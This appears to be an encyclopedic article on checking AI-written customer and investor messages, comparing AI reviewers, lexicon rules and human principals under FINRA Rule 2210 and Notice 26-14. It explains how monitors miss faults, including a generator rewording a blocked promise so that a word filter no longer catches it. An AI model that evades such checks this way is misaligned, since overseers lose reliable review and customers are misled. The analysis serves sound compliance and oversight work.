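# AI review of AI-generated communications, compared with rules-based controls and human review

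## Background: the messages, the reviewers and the rules in dispute

AI review of AI-generated communications is the use of one AI system to check what another has written, before or soon after it reaches a customer, patient or investor. The system that writes the message is the generator. The AI reviewer, which may be a separate system or only a separate call to the same model, judges whether the message contains an error or breaks a policy. Organisations are interested in AI review because a generator can write messages faster than staff can read them. Human sign-off and fixed rules are the older ways of checking, and people disagree about how far an AI reviewer can replace them.

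In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The same reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

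The sum is trivial, but the tribunal also held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The case is less useful for judging how often current models make mistakes, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and the exchange took place shortly before ChatGPT was released.

### What can be wrong with a message

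Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a policy. That is one of several kinds of error that a reviewer may have to find:

- a false fact, such as a fee or a product feature that does not exist;
- an outdated figure, which was right when somebody entered it and has since changed;
- a missing disclosure, where every sentence may be true and the message still misleads because a warning is absent;
- an implied promise, where the wording leads the reader to expect an outcome that nobody can guarantee;
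- a wrong application of a policy, where the message tells this customer that the organisation's rules allow something they forbid, or the reverse.

Reviewers have to check for these problems in different ways. To spot an outdated fee, they need the current price list, because the sentence looks the same whether or not the fee has gone up. To notice a missing disclosure, they have to know what the message should include. An implied promise may contain no statement that they could look up.

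In an invented example with several of these faults, a generator at a brokerage drafts an email to customers about a fund. The email says the fund "can't really lose money", gives last year's return as 8.2% when the fund's records show 6.2%, and leaves out the risk disclosure. The 8.2% might be simply false or might be the return from an earlier year, and a reader can't tell which from the email alone.

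### Who reviews, and when

A person could check the fund email, and at an American brokerage that would usually be a principal, a qualified supervisor who must now approve most retail messages. A rules-based control, a test whose outcome follows from conditions someone wrote in advance, could also check it. The familiar form is the lexicon, a list of words and phrases that raise an alert when they appear in a message, but a rule can also look for a required disclosure or compare a figure with a database. An AI reviewer, the newer option, checks the message against a policy written in ordinary language and returns a verdict, sometimes with reasons.

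Each of these can check a message at more than one stage. A check before sending lets the organisation block or correct the message before the recipient sees it. In a live chat, where the customer sees the words as they are generated, a check may run during generation and cut the answer off partway, by which time the customer may have read the start. Review after sending is too late to prevent the first harm, but it can lead to a correction and can expose a fault that recurs across thousands of messages. People can review before or after sending, but software does almost all the review during generation because a sentence can appear in a second.

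### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose that 100 messages go to a reviewer and that 10 of them are faulty. The counts below are invented as well.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty messages | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound messages | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are faulty before any review, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of faulty messages that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alert rate is the share of sound messages that it flags by mistake, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are faulty, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. This reviewer judges 89 of the 100 messages correctly, but more than half of its alerts are false.

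Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With recall *r*, false-alert rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If only 1% of messages are faulty, the same reviewer's precision falls to about 7.5%, or roughly twelve false alerts for each real one. On a test set where half the messages are faulty, it would be 89%. A buyer can therefore learn little from a precision figure without knowing what share of the messages was faulty.

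The table also counts whole messages rather than individual faults. The fund email has three faults, but a reviewer that notices only the wrong return still gets full credit for flagging the email. If the firm then corrects 8.2% to 6.2% and sends the rest unchanged, customers still read that the fund can't really lose money.

### The American rules for brokers' messages

The fullest public argument about who or what should review such messages concerns US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body that regulates its member firms, writes broker-dealers' conduct rules and files proposed changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator.

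FINRA's Rule 2210 covers communications with the public and sorts written messages by audience, as FINRA (2026) explains in Regulatory Notice 26-14. A message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication. A message to 25 or fewer retail customers in that period is correspondence, and a message that goes only to institutional investors is an institutional communication. A principal must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Firms may adopt their own supervisory procedures for the other two categories.

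The approval requirement does not cover posts on interactive online forums, or messages that make no financial or investment recommendation and do not promote the firm's products or services. The fund email promotes a product, so a principal must approve it if it goes to 26 retail customers in a month. If it goes to only 25, it is correspondence, and the firm could lawfully supervise it in some other way.

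The same content standards apply to a message regardless of how many people receive it. Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026) summarises them. A communication must be fair and balanced, give a sound basis for evaluating the facts and suit its audience, and it may not omit material facts or make false, exaggerated, promissory or misleading claims. The rule also forbids, with some exceptions, predicting performance or suggesting that past performance will recur. The invented email breaks several of these rules, and its faults are common. When FINRA staff review filed communications, the problems they commonly raise include misleading language, inadequate risk disclosure and poor presentation of performance.

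Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024), FINRA discussed this duty in relation to AI and described its rules as technologically neutral, meaning that they apply the same way whatever tool a firm uses. In separate guidance on Rule 2210, FINRA has told firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system produced them, and that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the rule's three categories, depending on their nature.

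FINRA has maintained this position since. Its annual oversight report of December 2025 had a section on generative AI, from which DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) concludes that FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures as their use of technology changes. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told Bloomberg's AI in Finance Summit in New York that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He also said that FINRA itself uses AI, including to inspect the advertising videos on firms' websites.

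Neutral rules can still be hard to apply. Whether a principal must approve an AI-written message depends on how widely the message will be sent and whether it recommends or promotes anything. A firm can settle both points before it prints a brochure. But when a generator writes a slightly different email for every customer, or answers whatever a customer asks, they may not be settled until the message is written. FINRA acknowledges this difficulty and adds that the potential speed and volume of AI-generated messages make it worse.

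### Regulatory Notice 26-14

FINRA published Regulatory Notice 26-14 on 9 July 2026 as a request for comment. Its central proposal is to replace the requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures, appropriate to its business, size and structure, that determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval first. The model is the existing standard for institutional communications, to which FINRA would add a non-exhaustive list of eight risk factors:

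1. how complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm or its representative is with it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, a group that takes in paid contributors and people who openly or tacitly endorse the content;
3. whether the message recommends an investment or promotes something that the firm offers;
4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party;
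5. whether it seems tailored to a particular audience or individual;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems with the firm's or the representative's communications, as found in the firm's own reviews or by regulators.

FINRA says firms "should consider" the factors, while Mayer Brown (2026) reads the proposal as obliging them to, so it is slightly unclear how binding the list would be. FINRA attaches no weights or thresholds, so two firms could reasonably put the same message in different categories. Most firms would probably put the fund email in the stricter category because it promotes a product and quotes performance. AI authorship is not one of the factors, which fits the neutral stance. The fifth factor may still apply to a good deal of AI-written text, because generators can easily tailor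 a message to one reader.

A firm that chose not to review every retail communication before first use would instead have to train its people in the procedures, document the training, and use surveillance and follow-up to make sure they comply. It would also have to keep evidence of all this and give it to FINRA on request. Firms would still need written procedures for review by a qualified principal, and a qualified principal would still have to review retail research reports before use. A firm could also continue to approve everything in advance if it found that cheaper or more suitable.

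The content standards would stay the same, and the firm would remain responsible for each message. Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* concludes that lower-risk content would have no safe harbor, meaning that classifying a message as lower-risk would not by itself protect the firm from liability. If a firm let the fund email go out unread, it would be responsible for the email and quite possibly for the procedure that allowed it.

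FINRA allows firms to use generative AI communication tools for review as part of a reasonably designed supervisory system, provided that they have vetted and tested the tools and continue to monitor them. It suggests that firms consider governance frameworks covering hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and data protection, along with continuing checks that the tools perform as expected. When deciding how to review AI-generated messages, a firm may also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the AI tool. FINRA does not specify a minimum recall, a maximum false-alert rate or a test sample size. It reports that commenters and others consider mandatory approval by a principal "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve retail communications.

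FINRA concedes that the change may reduce oversight of some communications, but expects no material loss of investor protection. It cites the unchanged standards and the duties of training and surveillance. It does not estimate how many faulty messages principals now stop before use, so its expectation is hard to test.

Other parts of the notice are less directly related to AI. FINRA would drop the distinction between static and interactive social media content, which now determines whether a post needs prior approval and has become hard to apply. It would replace the detailed disclosure requirements for messages containing recommendations with a shorter, general standard. Firms must now file fund communications containing certain performance rankings or comparisons at least 10 business days before use, but under the proposal they could file them within 10 business days after first use. New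 firms would still have to file widely distributed retail communications in advance for a year, but the year would start at their first filing instead of at registration. Filing adds a second human review to the firm's own, but usually a late one. In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after first use. They judged about 10% of such filings from 2023 to 2025 noncompliant, which matches the base rate in the table above.

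In the notice, FINRA asks the industry and the public four questions about AI. It asks how firms use AI to generate, supervise, review or approve communications, what difficulties they have in adopting and supervising the tools, and how they now supervise AI-generated communications, including people's role in that supervision. It also asks how it could help firms use AI to write and supervise communications more efficiently while keeping appropriate protection for investors. A separate question covers automatic factual messages, such as account balances, order updates and price alerts, whose content no person helps to create. FINRA requests empirical data wherever commenters can provide it.

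### Where the proposal stands

Comments closed on 11 September 2026. Three days later, Corso (2026) reported in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that a coalition of state regulators had urged FINRA to monitor more closely how broker-dealers use social media and AI to reach the public. In its policy agenda of 12 October, FINRA listed the proposal as under review following the comments and estimated that it would file a rule change with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. The SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication in the Federal Register to approve or disapprove such a filing, so a decision could come as late as the first months of 2028. The agenda separately lists guidance on using AI tools under FINRA's rules. FINRA held a roundtable on it in September and gives the timing only as the fourth quarter of 2026 "and following".

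No filing had appeared on the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page as of its newest entry, dated 20 November 2026. The page does list the 15 October approval of a different amendment to Rule 2210, which lets broker-dealers give projected performance and targeted returns if they meet conditions on audience, disclosure and record-keeping. According to The National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*, FINRA expects that amendment to matter mainly for institutional and other sophisticated investors. It does not change the approval rules for retail communications, so a principal must still approve the fund email before a brokerage sends it to retail customers.

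## The case for AI review at volume

A principal could read the fund email in a few minutes and would probably stop it. People who favour AI review accept this, but are concerned about the thousands of other messages that a firm sends in the same month. They argue that generators have raised output beyond what staff can read, that sampling leaves most messages unread, and that only software that responds to meaning can review them all. A word list can also scan every message, but it would pass "can't really lose money" unless somebody had listed that wording.

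### What a sample misses

In *Managing the AI Content Explosion in Financial Services*, Hoyle (2026) imagines a compliance team that samples 10% of communications when its firm sends 500 emails a month, and then has to deal with 2,000 a month. He offers these figures as an illustration, not as measurements from any firm. Jamie Hoyle is vice president of product at MirrorWeb, which sells software for archiving and monitoring communications, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

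Suppose the team keeps reading 50 emails a month and 1% of all emails are faulty. The 1% is an assumption added to Hoyle's figures.

| | Before AI drafting | After AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent in a month | 500 | 2,000 |
| Emails the team reads | 50 | 50 |
| Share read | 10% | 2.5% |
| Faulty emails | 5 | 20 |
| Faulty emails in the sample, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faulty emails nobody reads, on average | 4.5 | 19.5 |

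In both columns, the sample contains 0.5 faulty emails on average (1% of 50), however many emails the firm sends. The team still finds about one fault every two months, so it can't tell from its findings that the number of faulty emails nobody reads has more than quadrupled. In about 60% of months, a random sample of 50 from the 2,000 would contain no faulty emails.

These numbers are rather small to justify AI review. At three minutes an email, one person could read all 2,000 in 100 hours, which is less than a month's full-time work, so this firm could hire someone to do it. At the same rate, 200,000 emails a month would take 10,000 hours, or roughly 60 full-time readers. The case for AI review is much stronger at that volume, and for chatbots, because customers expect an immediate answer.

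Sampling also does better against repeated faults than against isolated ones. Hoyle warns that a single wrong performance figure could appear in 40 client emails and then in later marketing material. A random sample of 50 emails from 2,000 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 40, and whoever finds it can search for the rest. If the fault appears in only one email, the chance of finding it is 2.5%. A firm that mainly fears repeated faults can benefit considerably from sampling, although it may find them only after customers have read the emails.

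Firms can't choose to read only some retail communications, because a principal must approve each one. Extra output therefore means a longer queue or quicker reading. Hoyle says, without giving data, that compliance teams are receiving far more marketing material but haven't grown. He also suspects that AI drafting makes errors more likely to survive the adviser's own check. An adviser who writes an email by hand should, in theory, think about each figure, but may let an authoritative-looking number stand when editing a finished draft. If he is right, the error rate rises along with the volume, and the table understates the problem.

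An AI reviewer could help this team even if it isn't especially accurate. The hypothetical reviewer from the background section, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alert rate, would flag 214 of the 2,000 emails: 16 of the 20 faulty ones and 198 of the 1,980 sound ones. The team can still read only 50. If it picks them at random from the flagged emails, it will find 3.7 faulty ones on average, compared with 0.5 if it picks from all 2,000. For the team to be able to read every flagged email, the false-alert rate would have to fall to about 1.7% at the same recall.

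AI review is much easier to defend as a way to choose which messages people read than as a way to approve messages by itself. Even a mediocre reviewer is useful for the first purpose. If the firm lets the reviewer approve messages by itself, the four faulty emails it passes go out without anyone having read them, and the firm needs a reason to think four is acceptable. Hoyle argues for the first use, in which software replaces uniform sampling and picks out the messages that need human attention. He also wants firms to be able to explain to examiners why the software rated a message as low risk, as well as why it flagged one.

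### Who holds the view, and what they say they do

FINRA cites letters on Rule 2210 from Robinhood, SIFMA and Fidelity, among others. Of these three, only Robinhood's gives AI review as a reason to change the approval rule.

In *Regulatory Notice 25-07* (2025), a letter responding to a FINRA request for comment, the online broker Robinhood asked for a wider exemption from advance approval. It would keep the condition that an exempt message makes no recommendation but drop the condition about promotion, provided that a principal remained responsible for supervising the messages. Robinhood added that it "may be possible" for firms to develop AI systems that help principals supervise such messages without reviewing each one in advance, but it didn't say that it had built one.

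The exemption could cover more messages if FINRA and the SEC also narrowed the definition of a recommendation, as Robinhood asked. Robinhood argued that no reasonable customer of a self-directed broker (one whose customers choose their own investments) would take a widely distributed message as a recommendation. With both changes, such a broker could probably send the fund email to a million customers without a principal's advance approval, though the email would still break the content standards. Robinhood says the messages it has in mind are lower-risk, but the fund email probably would not be under FINRA's proposed factors.

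The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade association for American broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, agrees with much of the premise. Its *Regulatory Notice 25-07* (2025) describes a proliferation of digital channels and praises FINRA's risk-based approach to supervising them, which lets firms concentrate on the kinds of messages and channels that need review. But SIFMA's requests on Rule 2210 are for other changes, such as permission to translate account-opening documents without a new approval for each language and to put disclosures one click away from digital content.

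An AI reviewer would also have to go through trivial messages. According to SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), firms are unsure which messages the record-keeping rules cover, so they configure their systems to keep everything, down to "noted" and "running 5 minutes late". SIFMA says this has led to "massive over-retention", based on what it calls small informal surveys. Trivial messages lower the base rate of violations, which would hurt precision, although a reviewer should have little trouble classifying messages as simple as "noted".

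In *Supporting Modern Member Workplaces*, Fidelity's general counsel, Braceras (2025), makes eleven recommendations to FINRA, none of them for AI review. He complains that keeping too many messages slows a firm down when examiners ask for the relevant ones. That is a reason to want better search, and perhaps better sorting, but not a reason to let software approve messages.

Individuals who commented on Notice 26-14 write from experience in compliance. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* comes from a senior advertising supervision principal at Osaic, a brokerage and wealth-management firm. In Mannello's experience, the current rule often requires the same review for messages with very different risks. He says growing volume makes it more important to focus on recommendations, performance claims and complex products. He supports FINRA's proposal but doesn't say whether software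 should screen other messages.

Jaime Arroyave, a consultant who used to run compliance technology at a broker-dealer, considers large language models valuable for ranking messages and flagging risky text, but wants ambiguous or slang-heavy language to go to a qualified person by default. He also objects to the promise of reviewing every message, because software can't review messages the firm never captured. When a new messaging platform appears, firms have to wait for vendors to build and test a connection to it. He says capturing messages costs more than reviewing them and carries more regulatory risk. A system that reviews "all messages" therefore covers only those in the archive, which may leave out the newest channels.

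Someone can accept the volume argument and still not want an AI reviewer. Gupta (2026), in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, calls reviewing any one of ten thousand messages from a generator "theater" and concludes that firms should supervise the generator. Neither Robinhood nor any of these individual commenters gives a figure for how well an AI reviewer performs at a firm.

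FINRA reviews communications itself, and in Notice 26-14 it says only that it is exploring ways to use technology, including AI, to make its reviews more efficient and effective. Steve Randich, its chief information officer, said in the talk that IT Brew reported that FINRA uses AI in dozens of areas, including communications. Some of those uses are experimental and many are in production, he said. He didn't explain what the software does with a communication or how often it is right.

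FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, writes in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that FINRA's algorithms search hundreds of billions of market events a day for signs of fraud and manipulation, and that staff investigate what the algorithms flag. Hoyle recommends the same division of labour for emails. But reviewing emails can require judging what a customer would understand by a phrase like "can't really lose money", whereas trades reach FINRA as structured records.

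The newer tools Cook describes do work with prose. One summarises and analyses the complaints that investors file with FINRA, more than 10,000 a year in recent years, and another does the same for public comments on its regulatory notices. Staff also use an internal chat tool called FILLIP for tasks such as comparing documents and editing drafts. Cook mentions no tool that checks firms' communications against Rule 2210.

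FINRA's average review time for communications filed after first use fell from 38 business days in 2023 to 15 in 2025. FINRA doesn't attribute the improvement to AI, and it could have come from other changes in how the staff work.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer sends a model the message and the firm's policy in a single request and gets back a verdict. More careful designs split the review into steps, partly because a model asked for one overall verdict may miss a wrong figure in an otherwise sensible email.

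The reviewer first splits the message into claims that make sense on their own. Suppose the fund email reads, "The fund returned 8.2% last year, and you can't really lose money." A model would turn this into two claims, that this fund returned 8.2% in 2025 and that its investors can't lose money. It has to fill in the fund's name and the year, because a search for "the fund" and "last year" wouldn't identify either one. It also has to either keep or drop "really". Without that word the claim is a flat guarantee, which is easier to refute but isn't quite what the email says.

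Next, the reviewer retrieves a source for each claim. It looks up the return in the fund's performance record and the risk of loss in the prospectus, the legal document that describes the fund to investors. A mistake at this stage can make the rest of the review wrong. Many funds have several share classes with different fees and therefore different returns. If the search retrieves the wrong class, the reviewer will compare the email's 8.2% with the wrong return.

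A model then does the grounding check, judging whether the source supports the claim. The usual verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "not found". The record gives 6.2%, which contradicts the first claim. If the search found the prospectus's passage on the risk of loss, that passage contradicts the second. "Not found" is harder to act on, because the generator may have invented the claim or the search may have missed a good source.

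None of this can reveal the missing risk disclosure, because the email contains no sentence about it to check. The reviewer therefore also judges the whole message against a written policy. A guard model, which its developer has trained to sort text into allowed and not allowed, can do this. So can a general-purpose model with a rubric, which is a set of questions and instructions for answering them. The rubric might include questions about whether the message promotes a fund, whether a message that does so says that investors can lose money, and whether a reader would take any part of it as a promise. A firm can change a rubric by editing the text, while a guard model may need new training. However, guard models are often smaller and cheaper to run.

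The two kinds of check find different faults in the email:

| Fault | Check of each claim against a source | Check of the whole message against a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2% instead of 6.2% | Can find it with the right performance record | Can't find it without the record |
| "can't really lose money" | Can find it with the right passage of the prospectus | Can find it if the policy covers implied promises |
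| No risk disclosure | Can't find it, since there is no claim to check | Can find it if the policy requires the disclosure |

The firm needs one decision from several verdicts, so the reviewer scores each verdict and combines the scores. To score a verdict, it can use the probability that the model gives to the answer "contradicted", or it can ask the same question ten times and count the answers. Suppose that, on a scale where 1 means a certain fault, the wrong return scores 0.97, the missing disclosure 0.90 and the implied promise 0.85. The reviewer might use the highest score for the whole email. An average would work poorly for longer messages. If one false figure scores 0.97 and nineteen sound claims score 0.02 each, the average is about 0.07, and the email looks fine. A score of 0.97 can be read as a 97% chance of a fault only if somebody has compared past scores with careful judgments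 of the same messages.

A threshold turns the score into an action. The fund email scores well above a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alert rate, so the choice depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and how many alerts the staff can handle. A firm might reasonably set a lower threshold for performance figures than for tone.

A message below the threshold goes out. If a message is above the threshold, the firm can have the software repair it, block it or escalate it to a person. Some repairs to the fund email are simple, such as replacing 8.2% with 6.2% and adding a standard risk disclosure. "You can't really lose money" is harder to fix, because it may have been the point of the email. If the generator rewrites the sentence, the new text may contain new faults, so it ought to go through all the steps again. After one or two failed attempts,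 it would make sense to escalate the email with the reviewer's reasons attached.

Which of these actions the firm can choose depends on the message. If a principal must approve the fund email, the AI reviewer can only correct or stop drafts before they reach the principal. If the email counts as correspondence, the firm could let the AI reviewer make the final decision, as part of a reasonably designed supervisory system.

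AI review takes a fair amount of computation. For a message with ten claims, an AI reviewer might call a model once to split the text into claims, ten times to judge the claims and once to apply the policy, so 2,000 such messages would take 24,000 calls. But a firm can run many of these calls at the same time without adding staff.

### When checking is easier than writing

The best reason to trust one model to catch another's mistakes, even if both are the same model, is that checking can be easier than writing. In arithmetic, for example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 89 × 97 is right takes only one multiplication.

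Checking a message can be simpler than writing one. To answer a customer, a generator has to work out what the customer wants, pick the relevant facts from its instructions and documents, put them in order and sound helpful. The reviewer receives a finished claim with its source and has one narrow question to answer, such as whether the record shows a return of 8.2% for 2025. It doesn't need to be fluent, and it can answer "not found" as often as necessary, whereas customers would soon stop using a chatbot that did the same.

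Air Canada's chatbot is a good example of where AI review could have helped. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, so a reviewer given both the reply and the linked page would have had to decide only whether the page allowed claims after travel. AI review also looks promising for the translations that SIFMA wants to exempt from separate approval, though SIFMA doesn't propose it. The approved English document is a complete source for the Spanish translation, so the reviewer would only need to check that the two match.

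The advantage depends on having an accurate source, because a grounding check only tests whether a message agrees with its source. If a firm raises a fee and nobody updates the price list, a message with the old fee will pass. If the generator used the same list, the review just makes the firm more confident in the outdated fee. A reviewer can also misread a correct source in the same way the generator did, which is more of a concern when both use the same model.

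Broad questions also reduce the advantage. A reviewer deciding whether the fund email is fair and balanced has to consider who will read it, how much weight it gives the benefits and what it leaves out. Noticing an omission requires some idea of what a good message would have included, and forming that idea is a large part of writing one. A written list of required disclosures narrows the question again, but only for omissions that somebody foresaw.

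Some claims are much harder to check than to write. A generator can produce "our fees are the lowest of any fund of this kind" in a second. To confirm it, a reviewer needs the current fees of every comparable fund and some way to decide which funds are comparable. A reviewer can't check "This fund suits your plans" without the customer's file, and can't check a forecast of next year's return because the return isn't known yet. A firm would often do better to stop the generator from making such claims than to rely on a reviewer to judge them afterwards.

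## The case for rules-based controls, and where rules stop working

A firm can stop some of its generator's forecasts of returns with a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any message where "will return" appears near a percentage. People who favour rules-based controls would check as much of every message as they can with such rules and leave to judgment only what no rule can express.

A rule always gives the same result for the same message until someone at the firm changes the rule or the data behind it. An AI reviewer may pass an email today that it flagged last month because the vendor has updated the model. An examiner can also read the rule and see exactly why it stopped an email. Most rules run in a few milliseconds, so a firm can apply hundreds of them before a message goes out.

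*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes a similar case for AI agents, with examples from ordinary software engineering. Access control, for instance, gives a guarantee because the computer looks up whether a user has permission to open a file instead of estimating how likely it is. The paper also points out that many supposedly deterministic guardrails still use a language model to write or carry out the rules.

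American brokers have long experience with automated rules. FINRA's predecessor, NASD, once required firms to review all their representatives' correspondence about securities transactions. NASD dropped the requirement in 1998 because email had made it hard to meet, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007). People now make much the same argument about retail communications. The 2007 notice lets firms review correspondence automatically, manually or both. WilmerHale (2007), a law firm, names lexicons and random samples as the two acceptable methods in the regulators' joint guidance of that year. In *Smarter Communications Surveillance with AI*, NICE Actimize, which sells AI surveillance, attributes the wide use of lexicons partly to how easily firms can explain them to regulators.

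### Types of rule

The simplest lexicon entry is a single word, such as "guaranteed". On its own, it flags too much, because "returns are not guaranteed" is a standard warning. A compliance officer can narrow the entry with a proximity condition, so that it raises an alert only when "guaranteed" appears within five words of "return" or "profit", and with an exclusion for "not guaranteed". Proofpoint's *Financial Service Industry Best Practices for FINRA's Regulations on Electronic Communications Supervision* advises firms to add this kind of context to words like "guarantee", "cash" and "complain". Stemming widens the entry to include "guarantee" and "guarantees", and fuzzy matching adds misspellings such as "guarenteed".

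A required-text check raises an alert when a message lacks specified wording. A brokerage might require any message that names one of its funds to contain the sentence "You can lose money by investing in this fund". The software needs only the list of fund names and the exact sentence.

A number check compares a figure with the system of record, the firm's authoritative database. A rule can easily find "8.2%" in an email, but it also has to identify which fund, share class and period the figure describes. The check is most reliable when the generator must supply those details in labelled fields alongside the text. In free prose, a pattern that matches "returned 8.2% last year" will miss "gained 8.2% over the past twelve months", which may also refer to a different period.

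Approved templates prevent faults instead of detecting them. A principal approves a text once, such as "The fund returned __% in __. You can lose money by investing in it", and software fills the blanks from the database. The generator may choose the template, but it writes none of the words. A template would have prevented all three faults in the fund email. However, templates only cover messages somebody foresaw, and a mistake in a template appears in every message that uses it.

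A firm can also limit what a chatbot may answer. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Colang, a programming language from the chip company Nvidia that developers use to specify the course a conversation may take. With such a limit, Air Canada's chatbot could have answered every question about bereavement fares with only a link to the policy page. But the system must first recognise these questions. A customer who writes "my grandmother died and I have to fly home" hasn't used the word "bereavement", so the system would probably need a model to classify the request before it could apply the fixed rule.

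### The fund email under these rules

A modest set of rules deals with the email's three faults as follows:

| Fault | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2% instead of 6.2% | Compare the return with the performance record | Caught |
| No risk disclosure | Require the standard sentence in any message that names a fund | Caught |
| "can't really lose money" | Lexicon entry for "guaranteed" | Missed |

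An AI reviewer would probably add little for the first two faults. A rule can find them by comparing the email with a database or a fixed sentence, and it stays equally reliable however many emails it checks. But once the firm fixes those faults, the email passes, even though it still tells customers in one place that they can't really lose money and in another that they can.

A compliance officer who noticed this could add "can't lose money" to the lexicon, but that entry would still miss the email because of the word "really". A proximity entry that matches "can't" followed within three words by "lose" would catch it. That entry would also flag "never invest money you can't afford to lose", a common and sensible warning, so it would need an exclusion for "afford". The revised rule would catch this email but still miss "your savings are safe with us" and "the worst case is a flat year".

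Each fix to a rule covers a wording that somebody has already seen, but a generator can produce endless new ones. Automatic rewriting could make this worse. If a firm sends a blocked draft back to the generator with the message that "guaranteed" isn't allowed, the generator may replace the word but still make the promise.

### Context, language and upkeep

A lexicon also flags harmless messages because it matches words without considering context. In an example from NICE Actimize, an entry for "Don't tell anyone" flags both an employee secretly buying Microsoft shares and one buying toys for a child. Legal disclaimers at the foot of an email can also trigger alerts, and an email forwarded ten times may produce ten of them. An exclusion can suppress alerts from a known disclaimer, but the wording varies by company, country and language.

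Slang causes the opposite problem, since an entry for "collusion" doesn't match "let's double team it", another of NICE Actimize's examples. Most published complaints about lexicons concern employees, some of whom want to avoid detection, which is why WilmerHale lists keeping the search terms confidential among the regulators' recommendations. AI-generated customer emails usually aren't written to avoid detection, so coded language matters less in them than in traders' chats, and ordinary paraphrase probably matters more.

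Each language needs its own list of terms. SteelEye's *The Future of Lexicon Surveillance*, from another surveillance vendor, warns that a like-for-like translation of the terms isn't accurate. A brokerage that lets its generator reply in Spanish, Mandarin and Vietnamese therefore needs people who know how a salesman would imply a guarantee in each language. According to InvestmentNews' *SROs issue electronic-communications guidance*, regulators told firms that they must be able to review communications in every language they do business in. They also told firms that search systems might miss encrypted or password-protected documents.

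Required-text checks avoid some of these problems but depend just as much on foresight. If a firm launches a fund that can suspend withdrawals, the checks won't require a warning about suspensions until somebody adds a rule for it. They also can't assess whether a required sentence is prominent enough to correct the impression the rest of the message gives.

Upkeep seems to be the part of rules-based controls that firms neglect most easily. Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder*, a surveillance vendor's commentary on an enforcement case, says that the brokerage did not regularly test its lexicon, and added and removed words only to reduce false alerts, not to find new kinds of risk. This is understandable, because staff see fewer false alerts as soon as they delete a noisy entry, but they don't see the faulty messages it would have caught.

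A rule may also never receive the messages it is meant to check. *Market Watch 79*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a firm that believed for several years that its surveillance covered a certain kind of trading on one venue, when the data wasn't reaching the system. Alerts from other trades may have given the firm false comfort. That case concerned trades, but a lexicon that isn't connected to a new chat tool would also fail unnoticed. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that FINRA proposed random sampling alongside lexicons because lexicons aren't foolproof, but a sample from the same archive would miss the same messages.

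### How many alerts are false

A-Team Group, a research and publishing company, interviewed senior compliance and technology staff at 16 financial firms for a survey that Saifr commissioned. Saifr sells AI compliance software, so it benefits if lexicons look bad. According to A-Team Insight's *New White Paper*, one large global institution scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and raised alerts on 0.1% of them. Saifr's *Survey* puts the number of alerts at 7,000. Interviewees at many firms said that more than 90% of alerts were false, with some figures as high as 99%. These are the firms' own figures, and neither account explains how the firms decided that an alert was false.

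An alert rate of 0.1% and a false share above 90% can both be true because the first is a share of all messages and the second is a share of alerts. If 95% of that institution's alerts were false, the day would look like this:

| | Messages |
|---|---|
| Scanned | 5,500,000 |
| Alerts | 7,000 |
| False alerts | 6,650 |
| Real violations found | 350 |

The lexicon would have wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of the sound messages, but its precision is still only 5% because violations are so rare. To reach 50% precision while finding the same 350 violations, the bank would have to cut this false-alert rate to about 0.006%. An AI reviewer with the 10% false-alert rate used in the earlier examples would produce some 550,000 false alerts a day on the same messages. Surveillance vendors often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 95% here, while statisticians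 use it to mean the share of sound messages that are flagged, which is 0.12%.

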